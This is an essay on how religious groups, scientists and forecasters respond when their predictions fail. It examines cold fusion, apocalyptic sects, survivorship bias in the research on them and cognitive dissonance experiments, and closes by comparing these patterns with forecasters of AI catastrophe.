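The conferences provided what Festinger called social support. The Caltech physicist David Goodstein, who was friendly with some of the researchers, said in 1994 that they saw themselves as "a community under siege". He thought they were reluctant to criticize one another's experiments because criticism would give ammunition to their enemies. Nearly all the skeptics had stopped attending. This composition effect had removed the people most likely to notice a mistake, and Goodstein's account suggests that those who remained were holding back criticism.

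The group also replaced the name "cold fusion" with "low-energy nuclear reactions" and "condensed matter nuclear science". It thereby dropped the claim that physicists had found easiest to refute, that this was the familiar kind of fusion with its trillion neutrons, but kept the claim about heat. The Sabbath-keeping Adventists similarly kept their date and gave up the visible event, but the claim about heat can still be tested by anyone with a good calorimeter, an instrument for measuring heat.

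The main explanation for the failed replications was the first of Tetlock's defences, that the conditions had not been met. Researchers who reported heat said that it appeared only when the palladium held nearly one atom of deuterium for every atom of metal, and that the hurried experiments of 1989 had not reached this ratio. This kind of explanation can protect a belief indefinitely if nobody specifies the conditions, but these researchers gave a number that others could try to reach.

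In 2015 Google began paying about thirty scientists at several universities and a national laboratory to look for cold fusion again. *Revisiting the Cold Case of Cold Fusion* (Berlinguette et al., *Nature*, 2019) reported the results. The team tried to pack palladium with deuterium, heated metal powders in hydrogen, and fired deuterium at metal in a plasma. They found no unexplained heat and no other sign of cold fusion. But they had so much trouble getting enough deuterium into the palladium and keeping it there that they did not consider the original claim fully tested. Believers could take a little comfort from this, but after thirty years nobody had given this well-funded, open-minded team a recipe that worked.

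Some of the same scientists published a further result in *Nature* in August 2025. Chen and colleagues, working in Curtis Berlinguette's laboratory at the University of British Columbia, fired deuterium ions at one side of a palladium target while an electrochemical cell loaded more deuterium into it from the other side. They counted neutrons and found that the loading raised the rate of fusion by about 15 per cent. This was the ordinary kind of fusion that physicists have produced by bombardment since the 1930s, and the apparatus used vastly more energy than it released. The result shows that Fleischmann and Pons's idea of using electrochemistry to pack deuterium into palladium can modestly affect a real nuclear reaction, but not that they were right about their own experiment.

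### Careers, records and rivals

A Jehovah's Witness who doubted in 1976 risked losing friends and relatives if he left, whereas a chemist who doubted cold fusion in 1989 could return to a respectable career and risked his reputation only if he stayed. This difference in social pressure probably explains much of why researchers abandoned cold fusion so quickly. It also means that the researchers who stayed were a selected group, either unusually convinced or, being tenured or retired, unusually safe.

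A career outside forecasting can make a failed forecast easier to abandon, but it can also reduce the pressure to abandon it. Ehrlich's standing among biologists rested on his work on ecology and evolution, and in 1990, the year he paid Simon, he received both a MacArthur fellowship and the Crafoord Prize. He could have admitted that the famine forecast was wrong without losing his job, but nobody whose opinion he valued was making him do so.

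Written records of forecasts did more to help other people judge them than to change the forecasters' minds. Paul Ehrlich and Julian Simon signed an agreement for their 1980 bet, so nobody could dispute who had won. But Tetlock kept his experts' original forecasts, and those who were wrong still found reasons to stay close to their old opinions. Dorothy Martin's followers could leave the flood out of their books because no one was keeping a record of the prediction.

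Rival experts probably make the largest difference, though mainly to a field as a whole. Collins reports that when Tetlock averaged the hedgehogs' forecasts, the average did better than 95 per cent of individual hedgehogs and about as well as the average of the foxes, because the hedgehogs' extreme errors cancelled out. A field can therefore learn from stubborn experts who disagree, even if none of them learns much. Camping's followers at Alameda had no equally stubborn opponents in the room, and neither did the cold fusion conferences after the skeptics stopped coming.

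Sometimes people who keep their belief after a failed prediction turn out to be partly right. Alfred Wegener argued from 1912 that the continents move, and believed old measurements showed Greenland drifting west by many metres a year. Later surveys refuted that figure, and most geologists rejected his theory until the 1960s. The continents do move, but only by a few centimetres a year. A geologist who dropped the theory because of the Greenland error would have reached the wrong conclusion by following the evidence available at the time.

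Bayes' rule allows an expert to keep working on a theory after a failed prediction. If her confidence falls from 70 per cent to 25, she still thinks the theory has one chance in four, and she may reasonably continue if the reward for being right is large enough. In 2023 the US government's energy research agency, ARPA-E, gave about $10 million to eight teams to look for low-energy nuclear reactions, which it could do without believing they would find any. Continuing a research program after a failure is therefore a sign of irrationality only when the researcher is as sure as before.

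## How often groups survive a failed prophecy

Scholars of religion reasonably disagree about whether apocalyptic groups usually survive a failed prophecy. Many have held that they generally do, but Kelly argued in 2025 that the most common outcome is for the group to end.

### Zygmunt and Melton

In 1972 Joseph Zygmunt, a sociologist who had written a history of the Jehovah's Witnesses, described three ways groups adapt to a failed prophecy. In Melton's summary, a group may admit that it got the date wrong and set a new or less definite one. It may blame someone, inside or outside the group, for interfering with God's timetable. Or it may deny the failure and say that the prophecy came true, at least in part. The first two responses leave the group still waiting for the event, so it can be disappointed again, unlike a group that says the event has already happened.

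Melton thought that denying the failure was the usual response, not just one of three options. Festinger and his colleagues had assumed that apocalyptic groups form around a prediction, but Melton replied that they rarely if ever do. Members also share an account of the universe, along with rituals, friendships and a leader. When the date passes, they fall back on beliefs that no event can refute, such as God's control of history and the human tendency to misunderstand him. They reinterpret the prophecy as an invisible event, which Melton calls spiritualization, and repair the group by praying, singing and encouraging one another, which he calls reaffirmation.

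Part of this argument is circular, because it assumes that groups generally survive a failed prophecy, which is the question in dispute. Melton reasons that if a prediction held a group together, the group would disintegrate when the prediction failed. Since groups generally don't disintegrate, he concludes that something else must hold them together.

His main example is the Universal Link. Richard Grave said that in April 1961, while fixing up a rented house in Worthing, England, he met a bearded, Christlike figure. It pointed at a picture of the Annunciation, and the glass exploded. On later visits the figure called itself Truth and promised that "by Christmas morning 1967" it would have revealed itself "through the medium of nuclear evolution". A spiritualist newspaper carried Grave's story, and an artist named Liebie Pugh had independently sculpted the same figure. Groups formed around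 the world, each with a medium who relayed similar messages. Anthony Brooke, a former ruler of Sarawak in Borneo, toured Europe and America to promote the cause. Members took the promise to mean a spectacular atomic event that everyone would see.

The predicted nuclear event did not happen. Nellie Cain, of the Spiritual Research Society in Grand Rapids, Michigan, wrote that people were disappointed because they had considered only the literal meaning of the words. A year later she reported that cosmic energies had been pouring out for twelve months and that people were struggling to adjust to the new frequencies. She compared this to the disturbed balance of charges in an exploding atom, so in her account the nuclear event had happened. Melton found no noticeable increase in recruiting.

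This is a clear case of spiritualization but poor evidence of survival, because Melton cites three people who kept believing, gives no membership figures and follows the story for one year. Reaffirmation can't have played much part, since by his account the members were too scattered to give one another much direct support.

The Church of the True Word, another of Melton's examples, shows reaffirmation without spiritualization. A few hours after the members left their shelters, Mrs. Shepard asked them, "Did you have victory?", and they answered in unison, "Yes, praise the Lord!" They then reviewed the recorded prophecies and decided that none had predicted an imminent attack. They admitted misinterpreting the prophecies and did not claim that an invisible war had taken place. The Millerites who followed Himes had also admitted a mistake. Melton's own cases suggest that groups use whichever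 of Zygmunt's three ways suits them.

Joanna Southcott's followers fit Melton's theory best. She was 64 when she promised to give birth to a holy child, Shiloh, and several doctors confirmed the pregnancy. After she died, George Turner reminded her followers that the woman's child in Revelation goes up to heaven, and said Shiloh had gone there straight from the womb. According to Melton, most of them stayed, and two groups descended from them presumably still existed in 1985.

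### Dawson's thirteen verdicts

The sociologist Lorne Dawson (1999) tried to cover the whole literature in *When Prophecy Fails and Faith Persists*. He reviewed seventeen later studies, covering at least twelve groups besides the Seekers, and judged whether each group had survived.

Only the Mission de l'Esprit Saint, in Quebec, was rated "no" for survival. Five groups had survived "quite well": the Church of the True Word, the Jehovah's Witnesses, Lubavitch, the Rouxists of France and the Institute of Applied Metaphysics in Canada. The Unarians, a Californian flying-saucer group, had survived "fairly well". Chen Tao, a Taiwanese group that had expected God to appear in Texas in March 1998, had survived but "weakened". Jensen's Baha'i sect in Montana had survived "with difficulties", and Ichigen no Miya, a sect in Osaka, "barely". The Seekers, the Millerites and the Universal Link had survived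 "for a time".

By these verdicts, twelve of the thirteen groups survived. Three of the twelve survived only for a time, which in ordinary English means they did not survive, and excluding them leaves nine. Kelly points out that Dawson's own source on the Institute of Applied Metaphysics described it as already defunct, which leaves eight. If surviving means coming through in good condition, only five remain. The survival rate is therefore 92, 69, 62 or 38 per cent, depending on which count is used. Only the reduction from nine to eight corrects a fact, and the other two come from defining survival more strictly.

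Dawson wrote in 1999 that "many" groups survive. His *Keeping Faith with Trump* (2021), a short paper on voters who still believed that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election, makes the stronger claim that "most" groups do not give up or turn against the people who made the prophecy. For a group to withstand the failure, he writes, its leader must respond quickly and defiantly, with an explanation that fits what members already believe. Members must also find company, status and a sense of purpose in the group that they could not get elsewhere. It helps if the leader has prepared them for the explanation and gives them new rituals that commemorate the test of their faith.

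A quick explanation for the failure clearly isn't enough to keep a group together. Dorothy Martin produced the Christmas message within hours, but her group scattered within about a week. Jensen published his explanation within five days, and attendance still collapsed. Social support is a more plausible reason that groups survive, but researchers have seldom measured it before the predicted date.

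### Kelly's recount

Kelly re-examined the cases that Melton and Dawson relied on. He says that of the five groups Melton treated as survivors, two disintegrated at once, one suffered severe losses, and nobody can verify what happened to a fourth, which leaves one clear survivor.

The Seekers are one of the two groups that disintegrated, and they show why Melton and Kelly reach different totals. Kelly counted the group that had met in Martin's living room, while Melton counted her continued career as a prophet. Melton wrote in 1985 that Martin was still a significant leader among people who claimed contact with flying saucers, and he opened his article with one of her recent messages, which warned of great winds, fires and raging floods.

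Kelly has a stronger case about the Oak Park group, since it is the one whose prophecy failed. His general conclusion needs some care, though, because the most common outcome may not be what happens in most cases. If 40 groups in 100 dissolve, 35 shrink and 25 flourish, dissolution is the most common outcome even though most groups survive.

His title, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, also implies that the failure made the groups dissolve. Small groups of enthusiasts often dissolve without a failed prophecy. In his article on the Seekers, Kelly quotes the historian Eghigian, who found that local flying-saucer groups of the period came and went quickly, some within a few months. Suppose that 40 in every 100 such groups dissolve in an ordinary year, and 50 in the year after a failed prophecy. The failure would then account for only ten of the 50 dissolutions. Finding the real figure would require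 following similar groups that never made a prediction.

### The groups nobody hears of

Kelly's most important objection is survivorship bias. Many studies of failed prophecy examine groups years later, when surviving groups are much easier to find than defunct ones.

Suppose that 100 groups see a prophecy fail, and that 20 of them survive and 80 dissolve. The survivors keep an address, publish books and answer letters from sociologists, so scholars hear of half of them but only 5 per cent of the groups that dissolved. The scholars therefore know of ten survivors and four defunct groups. Even if all fourteen of their case studies are accurate, the scholars will conclude that 71 per cent of groups survive, when the true rate is 20 per cent.

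The same arithmetic can recover the true proportion from the known cases. In this example, scholars are ten times as likely to hear of a group that survived as of one that dissolved, so dividing the number of known survivors by ten gives one survivor for every four groups that dissolved. The table applies this correction to Dawson's verdicts, first as he gave them and then using the stricter count of eight survivors.

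| How much likelier scholars are to hear of a survivor | Survival rate if 12 of 13 survived | Survival rate if 8 of 13 survived |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 92% | 62% |
| Twice as likely | 86% | 44% |
| Ten times as likely | 55% | 14% |

Nobody knows which row is right. Depending on the row and the definition, the same thirteen groups are consistent with almost any answer.

One way to avoid the problem is to look only at groups that attracted attention before anyone knew whether they would survive. Observers were in Martin's house with the Seekers and in the shelters with Jensen's Montana sect, and a sociologist was already studying Lubavitch when the Rebbe died. Newspapers reported on Ichigen no Miya, in Osaka, four days before its predicted date, and on Chen Tao before the day it expected God to appear in Texas. If the True Word church was the one in Benson, it made the news while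 its members were still underground. Of these six groups, the Seekers broke up almost at once. The other five carried on, though Chen Tao, Jensen's sect and Ichigen no Miya were weaker afterwards.

That is a better record than Kelly's title suggests. But six groups is a small sample, and groups that get into the newspapers before their date are probably larger and better organized than most. A group of a dozen people meeting in a private home would go unnoticed, whether or not it was still meeting a year after its prophecy failed.

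### What counts as surviving

*After Prophecy Fails* (Sanada, 1979) describes a group that one could count as dead, dying or intact. Ichigen no Miya was based in Osaka, where its founder, a retired businessman named Motoki, passed on messages from a holy spirit. In 1974 the spirit told him that an earthquake would strike at about eight in the morning on 18 June. His followers handed out 100,000 copies of each of two leaflets, dug wells and pitched tents for refugees. About ninety people were waiting at the headquarters that morning when Motoki told a radio station that he would dissolve the sect if he was wrong. There was no earthquake, and he tried to kill himself.

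The group went on to explain the failure in all three of Zygmunt's ways. One member thought Motoki had misunderstood the spirit. In July a revelation blamed the followers for having hoped for a disaster so that nobody would laugh at them. By October Motoki was saying that God had moved the cataclysm into Motoki's own body, and that he had seen his body turn into the islands of Japan with a fire at the centre.

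On 6 August he told about 180 members that he was dissolving the sect and would return part of their donations. He planned to give the headquarters to the prefecture as a park, but the talks broke down after the sect asked the prefecture to buy another piece of the sect's land in return. The sect never disbanded. One member said it would certainly disband in the near future, which "may mean 1990 or even 2000". The daily rite continued, and nearly everyone who attended now spoke in tongues, which only Motoki had done before. This new practice served as what Melton called reaffirmation. Motoki also began to warn of a coming judgement, but this time he gave no date.

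According to official returns, the sect's membership fell by 69 per cent, from 5,613 at the end of 1973 to 1,762 a year later. But Sanada thought that the real number had probably never exceeded several hundred, because such returns include relatives and people who left long ago. The crowd at the headquarters was twice as large in August as in June, though Motoki had promised an important announcement, which may have drawn people. The sect's legal status did not change. Dawson's judgment that the sect "barely" survived seems a reasonable compromise.

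A change of name can mislead in a similar way. In 1989 Elizabeth Clare Prophet's followers in the Church Universal and Triumphant built and stocked fallout shelters in Montana and elsewhere for a nuclear war. CDAMM's online dictionary entry *Church Universal and Triumphant and The Summit Lighthouse* reports that the church still exists, but that the organization now mainly uses the name of its parent body, The Summit Lighthouse, founded in 1958. Someone who searched only for the church's name would underestimate how much of the organization is left.

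A recent anthology on how religions end distinguishes a religion's demise from its decline, which is more a matter of opinion. According to a review in Religion Watch's *Findings & Footnotes*, the anthology lists failed prophecy as one route to demise, along with money troubles, poor leadership and failure to pass the faith on to children. But the review adds that dead groups can revive and that new ones can grow out of them. A researcher counting survivors therefore has to decide how long to wait and whether a successor counts as the same group.

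| Group | Within about a year | Later | Dawson's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seekers | Scattered within about a week | Martin taught new followers for decades | "Yes, for a time" |
| Millerites | The joint campaign was over | Adventist churches with millions of members | "Yes, for a time" |
| Universal Link | Some mediums said that the event had happened | No figures | "Yes, for a time" |
| Church of the True Word | 103 of 135 stayed underground for all 42 days | No reliable record | "Yes, quite well" |
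| Jehovah's Witnesses | Still growing in 1976 | Shrank until 1978, then recovered | "Yes, quite well" |
| Baha'i sect, Montana | Eleven people at a regular feast | Still meeting in 1996, with fewer than 90 members | "Yes, but with difficulties" |
| Ichigen no Miya | Claimed membership down 69 per cent | Had still not disbanded when Sanada wrote | "Yes, barely" |
| Lubavitch | Shock, but no exodus | Many more emissaries, and two parties | "Yes, quite well" |

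Following a group for longer can make it look either more or less successful. The Millerites looked finished in 1845 but look very successful today. The Institute of Applied Metaphysics must have looked healthier early on than it did by the time scholars described it as defunct.

### Scripture and private revelation

Kelly also concludes that groups do better if their prophecy rests on an authority many other people accept, such as the Bible, than if they rely on a leader's private revelations, psychic powers or claim of divinity.

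This makes sense, because a preacher who has miscounted the years in the book of Daniel can correct his arithmetic without casting doubt on the book. A disappointed Millerite could also remain a Baptist. Someone who claims to take dictation from a being called Sananda has less room for error, because both the prophecy and the prophet's authority come from Sananda.

Melton noted, however, that a failed prophecy should be especially damaging to Christians, because Deuteronomy teaches that God did not send a prophet whose words do not come true. But the verse applies to people who claim to speak for God, and Miller claimed only to have read the Bible carefully. Neal Chase relied on the same distinction in Montana when he said that he made predictions, not prophecies.

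The finding is hard to test because many groups relied on both scripture and a prophet's personal authority. Jensen argued from Revelation and Zechariah, but he also claimed to be one of the people foretold in them. Mrs. Shepard uttered her own prophecies in a church that studied the Bible. Southcott had visions and matched them to verses. Differences in size also make the finding hard to test, because the scripture-based groups include the Millerites and the Jehovah's Witnesses, which were far larger than the others and could lose many more members and still survive.

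Even so, Kelly agrees with Melton's main idea that a group needs something besides its prediction to survive when the prediction fails. Melton assumed that nearly every group has this, while Kelly thinks that groups built around one person's revelations often don't.

The two sides in the dispute over survival also largely agree about recruiting. Stone (2009), in *Prophecy and Dissonance*, complained that scholars had reduced the theory of 1956 to a single test, whether believers actively proselytize after the failure, though Festinger and his colleagues had proposed that test themselves. Dawson thought the 1956 book had overemphasized proselytizing, and Melton wanted to discard its thesis until somebody replicated it. Melton had also noticed from the published book that the Seekers were trying to attract the press before the flood was due. Forty years later, Kelly found more evidence of this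 in the archive.

Neither side denies that people leave. Melton wrote that individuals, "even thoughtful leaders", might leave while the group survived. So a group can survive in his sense even after losing most of the people who had believed the prophecy.

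## Who leaves, who stays and who grows more certain

A group can outlast a failed prophecy while most of its members leave, so survival rates tell us little about individual members. Researchers have talked least to the people who left. Shaffir interviewed Lubavitchers who were still in the movement, and the Witnesses' yearly totals don't record why people dropped out. Observers did see some of the Seekers leave, Balch's team interviewed a handful of former members in Montana, and the journalist Tom Bartlett went back to people who had given up on Camping's date. Together they heard from a few dozen people at most, including some who had not left.

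The reasons people give for leaving should also be read with care. According to Balch and colleagues, people who left the Montana sect after 1980 usually mentioned disputes over doctrine or quarrels with other members, and none of those interviewed put much emphasis on the failed prophecy. It may have been a minor reason, or they may have played it down because leaving over doctrine is less embarrassing than having been wrong about a nuclear war. The failure may also have caused some of the disputes and quarrels.

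### What predicts staying

Melton distinguished between committed and peripheral members. A peripheral member is still deciding whether to believe and still making friends in the group, so he would lose little by leaving. A committed member who left would lose face and his "intimate relationship with the cosmos", so he works with the others to explain the failed prophecy. The distinction is sensible, but commitment can mean rank, sacrifice, friendships or years of membership, and these don't always go together.

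Prophets usually stay with their own movements, as Martin and Jensen did. Belief may not be the only reason, since Martin's husband told an observer that she "lives by publicity". Miller and Camping stayed religious but admitted their mistakes. Below the prophet, high rank seems to do little to keep people from leaving. Three of the first four defectors in Missoula had been central figures, and Balch's team later interviewed three high-ranking members who left in the 1990s. Martin apparently worried about her lieutenant, Charles Laughead. Kelly reports that when she heard in hiding that the Laugheads had sold their Michigan home, she asked whether Charles had seemed to be "selling out".

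Sacrifice is the predictor that matters most to Festinger's theory. Both of the Seekers who gave up their belief after the night at Martin's house had been lightly committed, and Bartlett thought that Camping's followers gave up more easily if they had risked less. But the musician who put his life on hold for four years then lost much of his faith, and Jensen's followers in Arkansas all abandoned his teachings even though they had planned to enter shelters. Bartlett interviewed the musician directly, while the account of Arkansas rests on a few interviews.

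Even if the members who gave up the most were always the ones who stayed, it would be hard to tell whether the sacrifice kept them there, because people who are surer to begin with give up more. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on recent dissonance research, points to studies of military conscription and fraternity hazing as evidence from outside the laboratory. Conscription is useful here because the state decides who serves. If it chooses by lottery, the men who serve are no keener beforehand than those who don't. The same comparison isn't available for apocalyptic groups, since none is known to have assigned sacrifices by lottery.

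Friends and family keep people in a group, though not necessarily as believers. A Witness who doubted could stop preaching and still keep his relatives. In May 1955 the Laugheads' eldest daughter was waiting with her parents for another saucer. She may have been the leader's 17-year-old daughter whom Festinger gave as his example of a skeptic. Close ties can also drive people out when they lead to quarrels, as happened in Missoula. The Witness totals cannot show how many members stayed for their families, because nobody asked the people who stopped reporting.

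The evidence that waiting together sustains belief is weaker than its prominence in *When Prophecy Fails* suggests. The believers in Oak Park kept their faith longer than those who had gone home from East Lansing, and those in Missoula kept theirs longer than members of Jensen's distant branches, but in both comparisons the two groups already differed in other ways. The Alameda meeting lost most of its attendance between May and October 2011, even though its members had each other's company. Some mediums of the Universal Link explained away their failed prophecy despite being isolated. Observers followed some of the East Lansing believers after they lost interest, but nobody seems to have interviewed, as a group, the people who stopped coming to Alameda.

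Longtime members seem more likely to stay in the group, but not more likely to believe the next date. Jensen's newest branches collapsed while the older Missoula group carried on, yet by the 1990s the Missoula veterans were the least likely to take a new prediction seriously. In 1996 Balch's team found one man who still cared a lot about the dates. He admitted to "feeling stupid" when they failed, and said he would leave if there was no nuclear war by 2000. The Witnesses' figures don't show whether the people who left after 1975 were veterans or recent converts.

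People leave more easily if they have somewhere to go. Most cold fusion researchers had other work, and many Millerites had churches that would take them back. The Montana sect is a partial exception. About a third of its members had college degrees, and members went to ordinary jobs the morning after the comet failed to arrive, but they stayed because membership no longer required much of them. Former Seekers could leave Martin without leaving the UFO world, although the connection could still count against them there. Early in 1955, Elizabeth Williams, the paid observer, was kept out of an important séance held by the Detroit medium Neva Dell Hunter because she was close to the Laugheads. No study measured members' alternatives before the predicted date, and there were too few interviews with leavers to make up for that.

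The best-supported reasons for staying in the group are probably having friends inside it and having little to go back to. None of the six predictors reliably identifies who will remain sure of the prophecy.

### Why those who stay seem more certain

If dissonance is at work, a person who has sacrificed a great deal should become surer after the failure, in private as well as in company. Social ties would look similar from outside, because a believer among friends sounds confident when doubt would hurt or alarm them, but his confidence fades when he is away from them. Under the composition effect, the group becomes more certain on average because the doubters leave first, even if nobody's own certainty changes.

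In Montana, members who had seemed calm in the first week admitted months later how badly they had been shaken. Ties to other members helped people accept less than the prophecy had promised. One member told Balch's team, "I think we all made a mistake", and explained that the group had become too caught up in physical survival to prepare itself spiritually. He kept his faith and his friends by conceding part of the error, but he did not grow more certain.

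The composition effect had begun in Oak Park before the last deadline. Besides the woman who went for a drink and never came back, Kelly lists followers whom the book calls "May and Frank", "Clyde" and "Arthur", who left or broke the group's curfew while the others were still waiting. This effect cannot explain the certainty of a leader such as Chase, who claimed a perfect record after a string of failures, though he may have been less sure in private.

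Dissonance is the hardest of the three to establish, because the evidence must show that the same person's belief grew stronger. None of the main studies of religious groups measured the same people's belief on a common scale before and after the predicted date. Tetlock measured increases among some of his experts, though not consistently. Experiments are therefore the best way to test for the mechanism, even if they cannot reproduce the loss of a whole worldview.

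### Believers shown evidence against their faith

Daniel Batson's 1975 study is the experiment that most closely resembles a failed prophecy, and defenders of dissonance theory cited it after Kelly's article appeared. *Rational processing or rationalization?* (2012), a blog post that takes its title from Batson's paper and quotes it at length, describes the participants as fifty high-school girls from the youth program of a Presbyterian church in New Jersey. Batson gave them strong but invented evidence against the divinity of Jesus. Those who dismissed the evidence did not change their belief, while those who accepted it professed a stronger belief afterwards.

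Batson compared the same girls' answers before and after, so the result can't be due to people leaving. That makes it better evidence of a change within the person than anything observed in Martin's group. But the effect appeared only in the girls who accepted the article. They were just part of a sample of fifty, and they had sorted themselves into that group, so they may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to dissonance. Batson also measured only what the girls said they believed. A girl who has just read an attack on her religion may mark a higher number in protest or to reassure herself, and feel no surer the next day.

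Other Christian students have changed their minds easily. Frederickson and Winter (2023), in *Changing One's Mind*, asked moderately conservative Christian university students whether the Bible was free of error and inconsistency, then had them read the four Gospels' differing accounts of the resurrection. Of those who had said there were no inconsistencies, 92.5 per cent changed their answer. *Dogmatic Behavior Among Students* (2002) reports a similar exercise, but in that one the most dogmatic students still insisted there were no contradictions.

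These results are compatible with Batson's. A Christian can admit that the Gospels disagree about the resurrection and remain a Christian, but giving up the divinity of Jesus would leave little of the religion. The students resembled the Montana members who gave up the dates but still believed in Jensen's mission. Nobody in these experiments had sold a house or announced a date, so none of the experiments tests Festinger's five conditions together.

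### The backfire effect

Political scientists have looked for the same reaction to ordinary factual corrections. In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler had 130 students read a mock news story suggesting that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion of 2003. Some versions added a correction citing an official report that found no such weapons. Conservatives who read the correction believed more strongly that Iraq had possessed the weapons than conservatives who did not, a result that became known as the backfire effect. In a revised experiment with 197 students, run the year after the first, the effect did not recur among conservatives in general.

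Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the backfire effect on a much larger scale. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019) they reported five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues they had chosen as likely to provoke it. They found no correction that reliably made people believe the false claim more. On average, people moved towards the facts, even when the facts embarrassed their own side.

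The psychologist Stephanie Anglin was similarly surprised when she gave people research findings that all supported the same conclusion. *Conflicting Evidence*, from Hobart and William Smith Colleges, reports that her results contradicted the older view that people keep or even strengthen a belief when evidence challenges it. She also notes that someone who sees two studies with opposite findings may have no good reason to change their mind. Some of the apparent stubbornness in older experiments may have been a reasonable response to mixed evidence.

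These studies tested whether people accept a correction to a claim that somebody else made. The participants had not staked their reputations on the claim and could change their answers without explaining themselves. The results don't rule out that a man who has spent his savings on billboards might become more certain after the prophecy fails. But they do count against the idea that people generally react this way to contrary evidence, which is how many people have understood *When Prophecy Fails*.

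### The multi-laboratory test of 2024

The standard laboratory test of dissonance, called induced compliance, involves no failed prediction. Psychologists have people write an essay in favour of something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. They remind some participants that they are free to refuse and simply instruct the others to write. Those who chose freely lack the excuse of having been told to write the essay, so they should feel more dissonance and shift their opinions further towards it than the others do.

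In 1983 Croyle and Cooper tested this with thirty people, in three groups of ten, on the subject of banning alcohol on campus. Those who freely argued for the ban changed their attitudes more than the others by 2.4 standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread. If answers follow a bell curve, about 99 in 100 of them changed more than the average person in the comparison group. Such a large effect from such small groups is reason for suspicion, since a typical effect in social psychology is about 0.3 or 0.4 standard deviations, which would make the figure around 64 in 100.

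*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reported a preregistered test based on that experiment. Thirty-nine laboratories in 19 countries tested 4,898 participants, more than 160 times as many as in 1983. People who were told they could refuse did not change their attitudes significantly more than people who were instructed to write. Vaidis said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* that the team "did not replicate the effect of choice on attitude change".

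The team did find that people who had argued against their own opinion ended up closer to the essay's position than people who had written about something neutral. A defender of the theory can argue that everyone who wrote such an essay felt some dissonance, with or without the reminder. But people may also have been persuaded by the arguments they came up with, and this result can't distinguish between the two explanations. The disagreement has continued, and in *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers et al. (2024) give their view of what can and can't be concluded from the failed replication.

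The test provides very little direct evidence about apocalyptic groups. A student who writes one essay makes some effort, but the next morning he has the same friends and the same view of the universe. The leading Seekers had spent months spreading Martin's messages, one of them had lost his job over it, and all of them had a public failure to explain. The test does weaken an indirect argument, however. Psychologists who defended dissonance theory after Kelly's article pointed to the thousands of experiments done since 1956, and the kind tested here was one of the most widely used. Anyone who doubts the story of the Seekers can no longer take the central finding of those experiments for granted either.

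### Evaporative cooling

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and the dangers of AI, offered a different explanation in a 2007 essay, *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*. Physicists can cool a cloud of atoms by letting the fastest ones escape, which lowers the average energy of the rest. Yudkowsky suggested that a group loses its moderates in the same way after a shock. Without their skepticism to restrain the group, the remaining members argue over a narrower and more extreme range of views.

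He cited *When Prophecy Fails* for a member who walked out when the saucer did not come. He began from the belief that such groups often return stronger and more fanatical, but the case studies it depends on support it poorly. The Jehovah's Witnesses, one of his examples, recruited less after 1975 and shrank for two years.

If weak believers leave faster than strong ones, the average conviction of those who remain rises, even if nobody grows more certain. This composition effect does not depend on the book, so Kelly's archival findings do not undermine it. But whether weak believers do leave faster is an empirical question, and Missoula is a reason not to assume it. Central figures defected there, and if they were among the strongest believers, their departure would have lowered the average.

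Yudkowsky also suggests that the people who stay then become more extreme themselves, because they no longer hear the moderates. This is a claim about changes within individuals, and arithmetic alone cannot show that it happens. After its losses, the imaginary group of 100 from the discussion of the composition effect has 30 strong believers at 9 out of 10 and 15 weak ones at 4, with an average of 7.3. If each person now moves halfway to the group's average, the weak believers rise to about 5.7, but the strong ones fall to about 8.2, and the average stays the same.

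So the departure of moderates can make the remaining moderates surer, a real change that an observer could easily miss. For the strongest believers to become surer too, members must do more than move towards one another's views. They would have to give each other new arguments or compete to seem the most faithful, which may well happen in some groups. Some Lubavitch messianists in London did make more extreme claims some years after the Rebbe's death in 1994, but nobody tracked whether they had been moderates, zealots or newcomers when he died.

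### How common doubling down is

Whole groups rarely seem to double down. The Church of the True Word, the Universal Link and the Sabbath-keeping Adventists recruited little after their dates passed, the Witnesses preached fewer hours, and recruiting nearly stopped in Montana and at Family Radio. The Seekers sought publicity for only about four days. Lubavitch did expand, though perhaps for unrelated reasons.

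Ordinary members more often keep the larger belief but become less enthusiastic about the prediction, or drift away. A few may become more certain in private, and the studies could have missed them. None of these groups left records nearly good enough to estimate what percentage of members responded in each way.

People who argued for the belief in public are the most likely to grow more certain after it fails. Jensen, Chase and Ehrlich all grew more insistent after their failures, and Tetlock's experts made their living by offering opinions. Batson also concluded that the more people publicly proclaim a conviction, the less free they are to change it. Some of this pattern may arise because public figures leave statements that others can compare, which makes their growing certainty easier to detect than that of private believers. Miller and Camping were also public figures, but they became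 less insistent, so having named the date may make doubling down more likely but does not ensure it.

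## Whether the findings apply to forecasters of AI catastrophe

People who defend a prediction in public seem the most likely to become more confident after it fails, and researchers who warn of AI catastrophe do much of their work in public. But they rarely predict a specific day. Most publish AI timelines, which are forecasts, usually spread over many years, of when AI will reach some level of ability. A common milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly any intellectual work as well as people can.

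*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known recent example, is a story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, with two endings, a "race" and a more hopeful "slowdown". It combines a forecast of what AI will be able to do with a forecast that it may escape human control. Events have begun to test the first forecast but not the second, and people on both sides of the argument tend not to distinguish them.

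### The comparison with religion

In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Geraci (2008) identified three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. The writers felt alien in this world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected to live there in purified bodies. He saw the same features in popular science books on robotics and AI. Geraci (2010) added that almost all these science writers rejected God, but that they promised immortality to people who uploaded their minds into machines, and that the old theme of salvation gave this promise authority.

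Geraci was describing people who hoped for heaven, but later critics have applied the comparison to people who fear the end. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council sets "AI doomers" beside a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions that the world was about to end. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, the essayist deBoer pictures his contemporaries waiting for "the AI rapture". Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) argues that so many predictions of technological apocalypse have won a following, and in such similar ways, that a common social pattern is probably at work, whatever the merits of any one prediction.

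Together these points make a serious argument. For two thousand years people have been drawn, both with and without evidence, to the idea that the present order will soon end, that a few people have understood this in time, and that what those few do now matters more than anything else. If people adopt the idea so easily, the fact that many clever people now believe a version of it is weak evidence that this version is true.

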